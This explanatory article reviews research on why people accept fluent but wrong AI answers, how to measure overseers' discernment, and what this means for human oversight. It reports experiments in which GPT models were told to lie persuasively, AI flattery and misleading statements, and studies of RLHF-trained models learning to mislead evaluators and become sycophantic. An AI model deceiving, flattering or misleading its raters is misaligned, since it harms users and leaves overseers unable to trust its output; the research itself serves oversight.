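# Who Accepts Fluent but Wrong AI Answers, and What It Means for Overseeing AI

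## What does it mean to accept a fluent but wrong answer, and how is it measured?

A fluent but wrong answer from an artificial intelligence (AI) system is false but well phrased, confident and plausible to its reader. Chatbots such as ChatGPT produce these answers along with correct ones, and people differ in how readily they accept the wrong ones. Most of the direct research on those differences dates from 2025 and 2026. It is relevant to deciding who should check the work of AI systems and what help they should have.

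*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments that include this question: if a new sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, when was the jar half full? The answer is day 9, because the starter doubles over the last day, but day 5 comes to mind at once because five is half of ten. A student who had worked out the right answer could then face an AI advisor arguing for day 5 in a chat window. In the first experiment, the advisor was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which was instructed to persuade the student of an assigned answer, true or false, to build rapport, and to lie if lying helped. The student knew only that the advisor might not always be correct. A typical conversation lasted a little over a minute and ran to about six messages, after which the student answered the question again.

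A student who switches to day 5 shows overreliance, which means following an AI's answer when it is wrong. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same definition and cites a stricter one from earlier research, which also requires that the person could have chosen better alone. The first student meets both definitions, having held the right answer and given it up. A second student, who already believed the answer was day 5 before an AI agreed, meets only the looser one. The looser definition counts both students, so a figure based on it can considerably overstate the harm the AI did.

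Overriding an AI means rejecting its answer after seeing it. A student who hears the advisor's answer and keeps day 9 has overridden the advisor. Overriding can be a mistake too, since people also override AI systems that are right.

Both terms describe behavior and leave open what the student was thinking. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, go further with the term "cognitive surrender", which means adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny. In Wharton Executive Education's *Thinking Fast, Slow, Artificially* (2026), Nave contrasts this with using a calculator, which does one specialized job while the person still directs the reasoning. But a wrong final answer looks the same whether the student stopped thinking or thought hard and found the argument convincing. Liu and colleagues criticize outcome measures in general for this reason, and they recorded clicks,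 scrolling and copying to observe the process more directly.

The people of most interest here are overseers, meaning anyone who rates, checks or approves AI output, such as a dermatologist with an AI's opinion on a skin lesion or a contractor who scores chatbot replies. The law increasingly relies on them. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes applications. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI systems that are more capable than they are at the task, for instance by having AI systems argue their case before a human judge. An overseer of such a system often cannot redo the work to check it, so they have to judge whether the answer holds up, and a fluent falsehood can mislead them.

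### Four traits and their measures

Cognitive reflection is the tendency to check a first intuition before answering. Psychologists measure it with problems that have a tempting wrong answer, such as the sourdough question. Gizmodo's *Cognitive surrender is a new and useful term* gives a better-known example: if 5 machines need 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5, since each machine makes one widget in 5 minutes. Shaw and Nave gave their participants seven reworded problems of this type. Because these problems were also the task on which the AI could mislead people, the study has no separate reflection score to compare with its other trait measures.

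Fluid intelligence is the ability to reason through unfamiliar problems, measured with a timed test. Shaw and Nave used 13 questions with a two-minute limit. A question of this general type might require finding the next number in the series 2, 6, 12, 20. The gaps grow by two each time, so the answer is 30. Unlike a reflection problem, which has a wrong answer that feels right, a series like this usually suggests no answer until the solver finds the rule.

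Need for cognition is how much a person enjoys and seeks effortful thinking, regardless of how good they are at it. Researchers measure it by questionnaire. One statement Jones and colleagues used reads "Learning new ways to think doesn't excite me very much", and agreeing with it lowers a person's score. Jones and colleagues used three statements, and Shaw and Nave used five. Pitts, Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, also used five, but theirs were about thinking through programming problems, which makes the score close to a measure of interest in programming.

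Trust in AI is a self-reported belief that AI systems are reliable. After the conversations, Jones and colleagues asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 7, "how likely would you be to follow the advisor's recommendations" in a real situation. This rating is about one particular advisor and partly reflects how the session went, so it measures something different from a question about AI in general asked beforehand.

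Trust is easy to confuse with reliance, which is whether people follow the advice. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, one group had an advisor that argued for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Those participants later rated it 2.5 out of 7 on the question above, yet it had persuaded 61% of them in the fifth conversation. Someone who reports distrust of AI may still follow it, which a questionnaire alone will not show.

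The traits are only weakly related. In Shaw and Nave's first study, no correlation among the questionnaires and the intelligence test was stronger than 0.19, positive or negative, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A person who enjoys thinking is therefore only slightly more likely than others to score well on a timed test or to distrust AI.

### The advice experiment

In the usual experiment, a participant answers a question alone, sees advice from an AI without being told whether it is right, and answers again. Jones and colleagues had participants answer 30 two-option questions and rate their confidence in each answer. They then picked five of the questions for conversations of up to five minutes and collected a new answer after each conversation. Some participants also got ground-truth feedback, meaning they learned the correct answer after each decision.

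The first answer makes this design useful because it shows what the person thought before seeing the AI's advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) lays out the possible results when the two disagree. If the person was right and the AI wrong, keeping the answer is correct self-reliance and changing it is overreliance. If the person was wrong and the AI right, changing the answer is correct reliance on the AI and keeping it is a missed chance to correct it. When the first answer and the advice agree, the second answer doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI, because they would probably have given it anyway.

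Other researchers give up some of this precision to make their studies more realistic. Liu and colleagues had 77 people use a chatbot to solve a quiz, summarize an article and plan a trip. The researchers inserted plausible misinformation into the chatbot's replies, then looked for it in the finished work. This is similar to seeding errors, which means placing known wrong answers among real ones to test whether an overseer catches them.

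Shaw and Nave also did not ask participants for a first answer. In their first study, 238 people worked on the seven reflection problems with a chatbot they could consult or ignore. For each problem, the chatbot was randomly set to give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Another 121 people worked on the same problems without AI.

That second group is the baseline for measuring how much error the chatbot adds. People working alone got 45.8% of the problems right, while those with access to the chatbot got 71.0% right when it was accurate and 31.5% when it was faulty. The faulty chatbot therefore raised the error rate from 54.2% to 68.5%, a serious increase of about 14 percentage points. People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it 79.8% of the time, but this follow rate overstates how often it led them astray, because the wrong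 answer was the intuitive one and some of them would have given it anyway. The follow rate also covers only the people who chose to open the chat, which they did on about half of the problems.

Some people who are unsure of an answer will change it whatever anyone tells them. In the last conversation the advisor always disagreed with the participant, so such a switch could count as siding with the advisor. Jones and colleagues used each participant's confidence to estimate how often this would happen. If c is confidence in the first answer, from 0 to 1, they put the chance of such a switch at (1 − c)/2, which is zero for someone who is certain and one half for someone with no idea. Average confidence on these questions was 21%, which gives a baseline of about 40%. The 61% who sided with the consistently wrong advisor should be compared with that baseline, not with zero.

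A more basic objection to all of these experiments is that following an AI is often sensible, because the AI is often right. Participants who defer to one that turns out to be rigged have made a reasonable mistake. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) address this problem in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* by asking about small visual details in films, such as the color of a team's uniform, which their chatbot almost always got wrong. The quality of the advice therefore could not explain any deference they observed. They also let participants decline to answer, which a forced choice between two options does not allow. In their first study, participants without AI declined 36% of the time and those with access to it 6%. In a later study, with no money at stake, access to the AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from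 about 30 to 76 out of 100.

Their design answers the objection only in part. It shows that people defer to bad advice, but the participants did not know the advice was bad, and deferring might serve them well with an assistant that is right 95% of the time. An AI that is always wrong also makes blanket suspicion look like good judgment, because someone who rejected every suggestion without reading it would have avoided all of the AI's errors.

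### Telling discernment from caution

Discernment is how well a person tells correct answers from wrong ones. Caution is a general reluctance to accept answers, right or wrong. Many common measures mix the two. Pitts and colleagues, for example, gave 50 students 14 programming problems, with sound AI recommendations on eight and flawed ones on six. They scored each student's "appropriate reliance" as the percentage of cases in which the student followed good advice or rejected bad advice. A student who accepted everything would have scored 57%, and one who rejected everything would have scored 43%, though neither would have shown any discernment. The scores differ only because more of the recommendations were sound than flawed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) cites a more demanding definition, under which appropriate reliance is the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect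 and to act on the difference.

Signal detection theory, a statistical framework for decisions made under uncertainty, separates the two quantities. Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice. Let H be the share of correct answers that a person accepts, and F the share of wrong answers that the same person accepts. Then:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

The function z turns a share into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first quantity, d' (read "d-prime"), measures discernment. It is zero for anyone who accepts right and wrong answers equally often and grows as the two rates move apart. The second, c, measures caution. It is negative for people who lean towards accepting answers and positive for those who lean towards rejecting them.

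For example, overseer A might accept 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones, while overseer B accepts 60% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones. For A, z(H) is 1.282 and z(F) is 0.253, so d' is about 1.03. For B, z(H) is 0.253 and z(F) is −0.524, so d' is about 0.78.

| | Overseer A | Overseer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers accepted (H) | 90% | 60% |
| Wrong answers accepted (F) | 60% | 30% |
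| Discernment (d') | 1.03 | 0.78 |
| Caution (c) | −0.77 | 0.14 |
| Right decisions when half the answers are correct | 65% | 65% |
| Right decisions when four in five are correct | 80% | 62% |

B accepts half as many wrong answers as A, but only by rejecting many correct ones too, and B is worse at telling correct answers from wrong ones. When half of the AI's answers are correct, A and B make equally many right decisions. When 80 answers in 100 are correct, A accepts 72 of those and rejects 8 of the 20 wrong ones, making 80 right decisions, while B accepts 48 and rejects 14, making 62. If only 20 in 100 were correct, A would be right 50% of the time and B 68%. Berger and colleagues reach the general result that leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person and can hurt when the person is more accurate than the AI.

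Counting right decisions also treats all mistakes as equally harmful, which they seldom are in oversight. In the earlier case of 80 correct answers in 100, A approves 12 wrong answers and rejects 8 correct ones, while B approves 6 and rejects 32. If approving a wrong answer does more than four times the harm of rejecting a correct one, B is the better overseer. A with a stricter standard would be better still. With the same discernment but enough caution to accept only 30% of wrong answers, as B does, A would still accept about 69% of the correct ones, compared with B's 60%. An employer can instruct people to be more cautious, but discernment is harder to get by instruction, so it is the better quality to look for in a person.

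Applying the formulas to published averages from two papers shows poor discernment in both but opposite tendencies in caution, a difference that a single overreliance figure would hide. Berger and colleagues pooled ten datasets with more than 41,000 human decisions on matters such as skin cancer, deepfakes and hotel reviews. When the AI contradicted people's own judgment, they adopted its answer 34% of the time if it was right and about 20% of the time if it was wrong. These rates give a d' of about 0.43 and a c of about 0.63, which indicate weak discernment and considerable caution. People who consulted Shaw and Nave's chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. Their d' was about 0.62 and their c about −1.14, which indicate weak discernment and a strong tendency to accept the chatbot's answers. Some of the difference in caution comes from the study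 designs, since Berger and colleagues counted only cases where the AI disagreed with people's own judgment, and Shaw and Nave could not isolate such cases. The advice also differed in form, with mostly bare labels or probabilities in the ten datasets and conversational explanations from the chatbot.

These figures describe groups. For a single person, both quantities are unreliable unless the test is long. If a test has seven problems and the AI is wrong on roughly half of them, there are only three or four chances to observe a false acceptance, and one lapse changes F by a quarter or more. A share of exactly 0% or 100% has no finite z value, so researchers have to adjust it before they can use the formulas. The noise in individual scores from short tests also tends to make a trait look less predictive than it is.

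### Reading the effect sizes

Studies usually report findings about traits as odds ratios or as effects per standard deviation, and sometimes as both at once. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an 80% chance means odds of 4. An odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. A ratio of 2 doubles the odds but not the chance, raising a 50% chance to 67% and an 80% chance to 89%.

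A standard deviation measures how widely scores spread around their average. If scores follow a bell curve, someone one standard deviation above average scores higher than about 84% of people. An effect "per standard deviation" is the difference in outcome associated with a difference of one standard deviation in the trait. Readers can therefore compare effects for traits measured on different scales, such as a timed test and a seven-point questionnaire.

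## Why do wrong AI answers sound right?

Wrong AI answers sound right partly because readers treat ease of reading, detail and confidence as signs of truth, and a false answer can have all three. Developers also train chatbots on human approval, which can make the problem worse because people approve some answers without noticing the errors in them.

### Easy reading feels like truth

Processing fluency is how easily a person takes in information. Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, tested whether it affects belief even when it has nothing to do with the content. They showed 229 students 32 statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white screen, some in colors that stood out, such as red, and others in fainter ones, such as yellow. Students judged the faint statements true about as often as chance would predict and the clear ones significantly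 more often. The effect was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, but the students were relying on a cue that had no bearing on whether a statement was true.

Repetition has a larger effect. In 1977, Hasher and colleagues asked people to judge true and false statements, including the false claim "Divorce is found only in technically advanced societies". Two and four weeks later, the same people judged a mixture of old and new statements. They rated the repeated statements as more valid, whether these were true or false, as *That’s just like, your opinion, man* recounts. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants and estimated its size at 0.37 standard deviations, after correcting for the tendency of small studies to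 report large effects. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the more often people saw a statement, the truer they rated it.

The usual explanation is that people take a statement being easy to process as evidence that it is true. Clear or familiar statements take less effort to process, and *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* stresses that readers notice this ease but not its source. In everyday life, ease and truth often go together, since a coherent argument is easier to follow than a muddled one, so people learn to rely on ease. The habit misleads them when the ease comes from something else, such as font color, repetition or a chatbot's command of grammar.

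*Illusory implications* describes a rival explanation by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, in which people believe any idea they entertain and must then make an effort to disbelieve it. This does not explain why color mattered, because the students read the faint statements too, but it does fit another of Ye and colleagues' results. The later effect of repetition was 0.47 standard deviations when people first read a statement passively, but only 0.10 when they first had to judge whether it was true. An overseer who judges every answer should therefore be less exposed to the effect than one who skims, although this protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no detectable difference, but cues that particular statements were false reversed the effect on average.

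These experiments used single sentences, mostly trivia, so applying their results to a chatbot's argument is an inference. According to *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)*, the effect appears reliably only when people see easy and hard items together, so someone who reads only polished answers might stop treating polish as a sign of truth. But an overseer often compares a smooth paragraph with their own half-formed doubt, and that contrast makes the paragraph more convincing.

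### Do some people resist the effect?

Ye and colleagues write that cognitive ability, thinking style and knowledge appear to have little impact on the illusory truth effect. But the individual studies that Zajdler and Schnuerch (2026) review in *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* have mixed results. One series of large studies found that neither cognitive ability nor a preference for deliberation changed the effect, while another team found that a preference for deliberation did change it. Two studies found no link between the effect and need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thought. A third found a larger effect in people with a high need for cognition, but did not replicate this in its next experiment.

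Zajdler and Schnuerch suspect poor measurement. Reliability is the correlation that researchers would expect between people's scores if the same people took the same test twice. For these experiments it is:

reliability = γ² / (γ² + 2/L)

L is the number of repeated statements each person judges, with an equal number of new ones. γ is the size of real differences between people relative to the random noise in a single judgment. Across the datasets that Zajdler and Schnuerch reanalyzed, the median γ was 0.41, and at that value a test needs an L of about 36 to reach a reliability of 0.75. The median reliability was 0.62. Unreliable scores multiply a correlation by the square root of the reliability, so at the median, a true correlation of 0.30 between a trait and the effect would show up as about 0.24. A large study would still detect a strong trait effect despite that loss. But γ fell as low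 as 0.03 in some experiments, and a null result from one of those is almost no evidence that a trait has no effect.

A 2026 replication, *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, found that people with higher cognitive reflection were more cautious, giving lower truth ratings overall, but repetition raised their ratings about as much as anyone else's. People do seem to differ in how susceptible they are to repetition. A 2020 reanalysis, *The truth revisited*, concluded that some people truly rate repeated statements as less valid, though Zajdler and Schnuerch cite later work suggesting that nobody does. So far no trait reliably predicts who is more susceptible.

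### Explanation and confidence pass for competence

A chatbot also gives reasons, and reasons make a wrong answer more persuasive. In their third experiment, Jones and colleagues had an AI advisor contradict the correct answer that each participant was most confident in. Participants were about 95% confident in these answers on average, yet a message that simply named a wrong answer as correct persuaded 17% of them, and a conversation persuaded 42%. The conversation added give-and-take as well as explanation, so the experiment does not show how much each contributed.

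Confidence is a reasonable guide to competence when it tracks accuracy. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, found that confidence tracked accuracy only loosely in five AI models. Each model answered newly generated reasoning questions and estimated its chance of being right. The models overestimated their accuracy by between 20% and 60%, and the weaker ones were about as confident as the stronger ones. Human participants got 66% of the questions right and thought they had got 70%. When people put their chances at 50%, they were right 54% of the time, whereas the models' overconfidence mostly grew as their stated confidence fell. A model's claim to be 80% sure is therefore less reliable than a person's.

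In a second experiment, participants could revise their answers after seeing a model's. Their accuracy rose by 5.6 to 7 percentage points, but their confidence rose more, so their overconfidence grew from about 4 points to about 8. When participants also saw how confident the model was, their overconfidence nearly tripled from its starting level, with no significant further gain in accuracy. These changes came from people who had been unsure of their own answers. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and newer models' stated confidence may match their accuracy better, but people would still tend to take that confidence at face value.

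### What AI persuaders do when they defend a falsehood

Jones and colleagues also analyzed what advisors wrote in the four experiments, which included 3,563 conversations, most with an AI and some with a human advisor. They chose 14 features to look for, such as flattery and the use of mathematics. Two researchers labeled a sample by hand, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then labeled every conversation. Its labels matched the researchers' labels about as well as the researchers' labels matched each other.

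When the AI advisors argued for a wrong answer, they made false claims in 94% of conversations, compared with 7% when they argued for the right one. They made misleading statements, which are technically true but point towards the wrong answer, in 68% and 5% of conversations respectively. When arguing for the wrong answer, they were also more likely to grant that the other person's view was understandable, and less likely to use mathematics or appeal to scientific laws. They almost never misled people without also stating something false, which is mildly good news for overseers because false statements are easier to check than misleading ones.

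Flattery (odds ratio 1.55) and misleading statements (1.51) were associated with successful persuasion among people who had disagreed with the AI. An odds ratio of 1.55 is the difference between a 50% chance of persuading someone and a chance of about 61%. Appeals to authority and acknowledging the other person's view were associated with failure.

These results don't prove that the tactics caused the outcomes. An AI may flatter someone because they have just changed their mind, or acknowledge a view because the person holding it is resisting. To reduce this problem, Jones and colleagues looked only at the AI's opening message and adjusted for features of the participant's opening message, such as its length and whether it expressed disagreement. Flattery still predicted success, with an odds ratio of 2.49, but misleading statements no longer did. People who attract early flattery might be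 easier to persuade for reasons the adjustment missed, and only an experiment that assigned flattery at random could rule this out. The label for misleading statements was also unreliable, since the two researchers' agreement on it was 0.36 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The fourth experiment by Jones and colleagues gives another reason to doubt that an AI needs flattery to persuade people. The experiment switched to GPT-5, which flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions. GPT-5 still won over 83% of the people who disagreed with it in their first conversation.

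Some falsehoods are harder to defend than others. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 on the sourdough question, it gave up and admitted the right answer 54% of the time. On 11 of the 30 questions, no advisor ever gave up. GPT-5 never gave up in 702 conversations, although Jones and colleagues had by then dropped the sourdough question and several others. In the last conversation of the fourth experiment, human advisors succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, compared with 78% and 63% for GPT-5. The gap looks smaller for GPT-5, but the difference between the two gaps was not statistically significant.

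### Training on human approval

These advisors made false claims because Jones and colleagues had told them to defend false answers. Ordinary chatbots get no such instruction, so their convincing errors need another explanation, which may be how developers train them.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard method for turning a raw language model into an assistant. People score or compare the model's answers. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, and adjust the original model until it produces answers that the reward model scores highly. The raters' judgments are the only check in this process on whether an answer is true, so an answer with an error they miss is rewarded as if it were correct.

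Some algebra shows when this matters most. As before, let H be the share of correct answers that a rater approves and F the share of wrong ones, and let p be the share of the model's answers that are correct. Then:

approval rate = pH + (1 − p)F

Training can raise the approval rate by making the model correct more often, which increases p, or by making its errors more convincing, which increases F. Suppose a rater approves 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. Raising accuracy by ten points adds 3 points of approval, whatever the starting accuracy. Raising F by ten points adds 2 points if the model is right 80% of the time, but 5 points if it is right half the time. Below 70% accuracy, making errors more convincing raises approval more than an equal gain in accuracy does. The calculation leaves out how hard each gain is to achieve, but it suggests that the incentive to mislead is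 strongest on tasks where the model is least accurate.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known test of this idea. The researchers used two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer about a story, while 10 students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests. The evaluators did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. Wen and colleagues measured how often the evaluators approved wrong answers, counting only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

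| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers approved before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward model built on general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

RLHF barely changed the models' accuracy. Evaluators spent slightly longer on each program after RLHF than before, so they had not become lazy. The story model had learned to invent plausible statistics and to stop contradicting itself within an argument. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests an evaluator was likely to try. One such program passed every test the evaluators wrote but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's attempt.

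There is now serious doubt that this experiment shows what ordinary training does, although researchers often cite it as evidence of that. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the experiment's code for their ICLR Blogposts article *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2026). They found that the training program cut off the stories so early that 86% to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model was never given the stories. In the formula's terms, the story model had almost no way to increase p, and doing so would have raised its reward only a little, so persuasion was the main route to a higher reward.

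Chandna and colleagues then reran the story task with the general reward model. With a newer language model, complete stories and some smaller changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the original pattern of rising reward without rising accuracy disappeared. When they cut the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore cannot fully explain the original result, which seems to have depended on several details of the set-up. Wen and colleagues replied that they had deliberately withheld the stories from the reward model because real raters lack the time to check long texts, but their paper does not mention this.

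The criticism has limits too. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model, whose training program cut off about a third of the problems. They also accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The 2024 experiment still shows that a model can learn to fool careful people when it cannot find the right answer and its reward does not depend on finding it. It is unknown how often commercial training meets those conditions.

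Other work from 2025 and 2026 supports the general concern but does not settle that question. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) compared models before and after RLHF. The share of responses with a perfect satisfaction score rose to more than 80%, but four kinds of misleading language also became more frequent. On questions about politics, weasel words rose by about 9.8% and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, by about 4.1%. These figures measure what the models wrote, not how many people believed it. *The Polite Liar* (2025) argues from reasoning and earlier research, without a new experiment, that training teaches models to sound sure because raters often prefer a confident answer with a slight error to a hedged and accurate one. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which a bias in raters' preferences tilts the reward, and then the trained model's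 behavior, toward telling users what they want to hear.

In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the model replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who reported feeling like both a god and a prophet. Chandna and colleagues attribute such failures in commercial systems to training on user feedback, which they distinguish from the judgments of paid raters. Users have little reason to check an answer they enjoy, even though a paid rater would be supposed to check it.

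### How many approved answers are wrong?

Convincing errors matter to an employer because they end up among the approved answers. If w is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, then:

share of approvals that are wrong = wF / (wF + (1 − w)H)

Overseer A, from the earlier example, approves 90% of correct answers and 60% of wrong ones. If 20 answers in 100 are wrong, this overseer approves 72 correct answers and 12 wrong ones, so 14% of the approvals are wrong. If 50 in 100 are wrong, the overseer approves 45 correct answers and 30 wrong ones, so 40% of the approvals are wrong, even though the overseer's skill is the same. The table also shows the results if the AI's errors become more convincing and the same overseer approves 80% of them.

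| Wrong answers the overseer approves | AI answers that are wrong | Answers approved | Approvals that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 20% | 84% | 14% |
| 60% | 50% | 75% | 40% |
| 80% | 20% | 88% | 18% |
| 80% | 50% | 85% | 47% |

When two AIs each get half their answers wrong, the more convincing one has an approval rate of 85%, compared with 75% for the other. A developer who tracked only approval would record the more convincing AI as an improvement, though it is no more accurate.

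Approval multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by H/F, which is 1.5 for the original overseer. Odds of 4 to 1 become 6 to 1, and even odds become 3 to 2. If half the answers are wrong and an employer wants no more than 5% of approvals to be wrong, H/F has to be at least 19. An overseer who still approved 90% of correct answers would have to approve fewer than 5% of wrong ones. That requires a discernment score (d') of about 3, whereas the group averages calculated earlier from published data were 0.43 and 0.62.

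## Do reflective, intelligent or thought-loving people resist better?

Reflective people are better than others at spotting false news, but the direct evidence that they are also better at spotting false AI answers is weaker. People who do well on a timed reasoning test, or who enjoy effortful thought, follow wrong AI advice less than others in some experiments but not all. A large study that gave participants a separate reflection test found no clear protection from reflection.

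### Reflection and false news

In *Susceptibility to online misinformation*, Sultan, Tump and colleagues (2024) combined the raw data from 31 American experiments in which 11,561 people judged whether news headlines were true or false. On average, people were right 68% of the time. The analysis used signal detection theory to separate discernment (d'), the ability to tell true headlines from false ones, from caution (c), the tendency to call headlines false. People who scored higher on a reflection test had better discernment, with an estimated effect of 0.66 compared with an average d' of 1.19. They were also more cautious, with an effect of 0.19 on c.

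Reflective people are much better at disbelieving false headlines but only a little better at believing true ones. Since z(H) = d'/2 − c and z(F) = −d'/2 − c, a gain of 0.66 in d' and 0.19 in c raises z(H) by only 0.14 but lowers z(F) by 0.52. *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* similarly reports that people with higher reflection scores believed false headlines about the pandemic less than other people did, and believed true ones about as much. Reflection made more difference when people judged accuracy than when they said what they would share, which is mildly encouraging because overseers have to judge accuracy.

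Reflective people are also more likely to reject "pseudo-profound nonsense", according to *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter*. These are sentences like "Silence is the geometry of becoming", which sound deep but have no clear meaning. Like fluent wrong answers, they appeal to readers because of their wording. But careful reading is enough to expose them, whereas someone who doesn't know the right dose of a drug can miss a false claim about it however carefully they read.

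False headlines often contain a clue as well, an outrageous claim that reflective people seem to take as a sign that the story is fake. *Determinants of individuals' belief in fake news* describes work by the psychologists Gordon Pennycook and David Rand, who found that the benefit of reflection depended on how plausible a headline was. Fluent wrong answers are plausible by definition, so they lack this clue, and reflection may not help people spot them.

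Reflection can also work against accuracy when people care about the answer. *Distractions, analytical thinking and falling for fake news* discusses the view that analytical thinking can help false claims spread as well as stop them. In line with this, Sultan and colleagues found that reflective people leaned more strongly than others towards believing headlines that suited their politics.

The evidence that need for cognition protects against false news is weaker. *Emotional responses and engagement with misinformation in adolescents* notes that some studies find little or no consistent relation between need for cognition and belief in misinformation after accounting for general cognitive ability. Education, which an employer might use as a stand-in for these traits, had no clear effect on discernment in the data that Sultan and colleagues pooled, though more educated people were slightly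 more inclined to call headlines true.

### A chatbot that was sometimes wrong

Shaw and Nave tested whether such traits matter when the false claim comes from a chatbot, in this case one running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Across three experiments, 1,372 participants gave 9,593 answers. In the first experiment, in a university laboratory, the chatbot raised participants' accuracy when its answers were right and lowered it when they were wrong. The second experiment put some participants under time pressure, and the third gave some participants bonuses and feedback. Participants took the two-minute intelligence test and the need for cognition questionnaire after finishing the problems.

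Across the three experiments, people's odds of answering correctly were about 16 times as high when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong. This ratio should be larger for people who depend more on the chatbot. It was smaller for people with higher fluid intelligence (odds ratio 0.69 per standard deviation) and slightly smaller for people with a higher need for cognition (0.83). The second estimate is less certain (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.98).

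These odds ratios are easy to misread because they multiply the ratio of 16. The ratio falls to about 11 for someone one standard deviation above average in fluid intelligence, and to about 13 for someone equally far above average in need for cognition. Suppose all three people get 80% of the problems right when the chatbot is right. When it is wrong, the average person gets 20% right, the person with a high need for cognition 23%, and the highly intelligent person still only 27%.

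The pooled figures also hide considerable inconsistency. The table gives the odds ratios per standard deviation for different outcomes.

| Outcome | Fluid intelligence | Need for cognition |
|---|---|---|
| First study: right answer despite a faulty chatbot | 1.96 | 1.86 |
| First study: opening the chat | 0.70 (not significant) | 0.65 |
| First study: following faulty advice after opening the chat | 0.23 | 0.74 (not significant) |
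| Second study: following the chatbot after opening the chat | 1.09 (not significant) | 0.84 (not significant) |
| All studies: following a faulty chatbot rather than correcting it | 0.37 | 0.46 |

In the first study, people with a high need for cognition opened the chat less often, but once they had, they were not clearly better at rejecting wrong advice. Part of their advantage may be that they ask for less help. Reflective people are also less likely to leave their thinking to internet searches, according to *Cognitive reflection correlates with behavior on Twitter*. Asking less would protect an ordinary user but not an overseer, whose job is to read the AI's answer.

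The non-significant results are not strong evidence that the traits have no effect. For need for cognition and following faulty advice, the confidence interval in the first study ran from 0.36 to 1.51, which is consistent with both strong protection and some harm. A relation did appear when Shaw and Nave pooled all cases in which someone consulted a faulty chatbot. People followed the chatbot in 73.2% of these cases, rejected its answer and got the problem right in 19.7%, and rejected its answer but still got the problem wrong in 7.1%. A higher need for cognition cut the odds of following the chatbot, rather than rejecting it and answering correctly, by more than half, and higher fluid intelligence cut them by nearly two-thirds.

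The second study may have found no link with fluid intelligence for a different reason. That analysis seems to have counted how often people followed any advice, right or wrong, which doesn't show whether they could tell the two apart. If right and wrong advice are equally common, someone who follows 90% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice has the same overall rate, 75%, as someone who can't tell them apart and follows 75% of each.

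One comparison in the second study makes the evidence on need for cognition look much stronger than it is. People who used the chatbot at least twice averaged 3.36 on need for cognition, while those who used it once or never averaged 3.57. Shaw and Nave report a p-value below one in a billion. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if there were no real one. But the calculation had about 2,400 degrees of freedom, so it treated the data as roughly 2,400 separate observations, although only 485 people took part. It appears to have counted each person once for every problem. A regression on the same question gave a p-value of 0.10, which is weak evidence.

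The first study also measured need for closure, a preference for definite answers over open questions. It was unrelated to accuracy or to opening the chat, but people who scored high on it adopted the chatbot's answers more often (odds ratio 2.11). This association was only just significant and was one of many tested, so it could easily be due to chance.

### Solving the problem or resisting the chatbot?

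A more serious difficulty with all of these results is that the chatbot's wrong answer was always the tempting one, so anyone who could solve the problem already had a reason to reject it.

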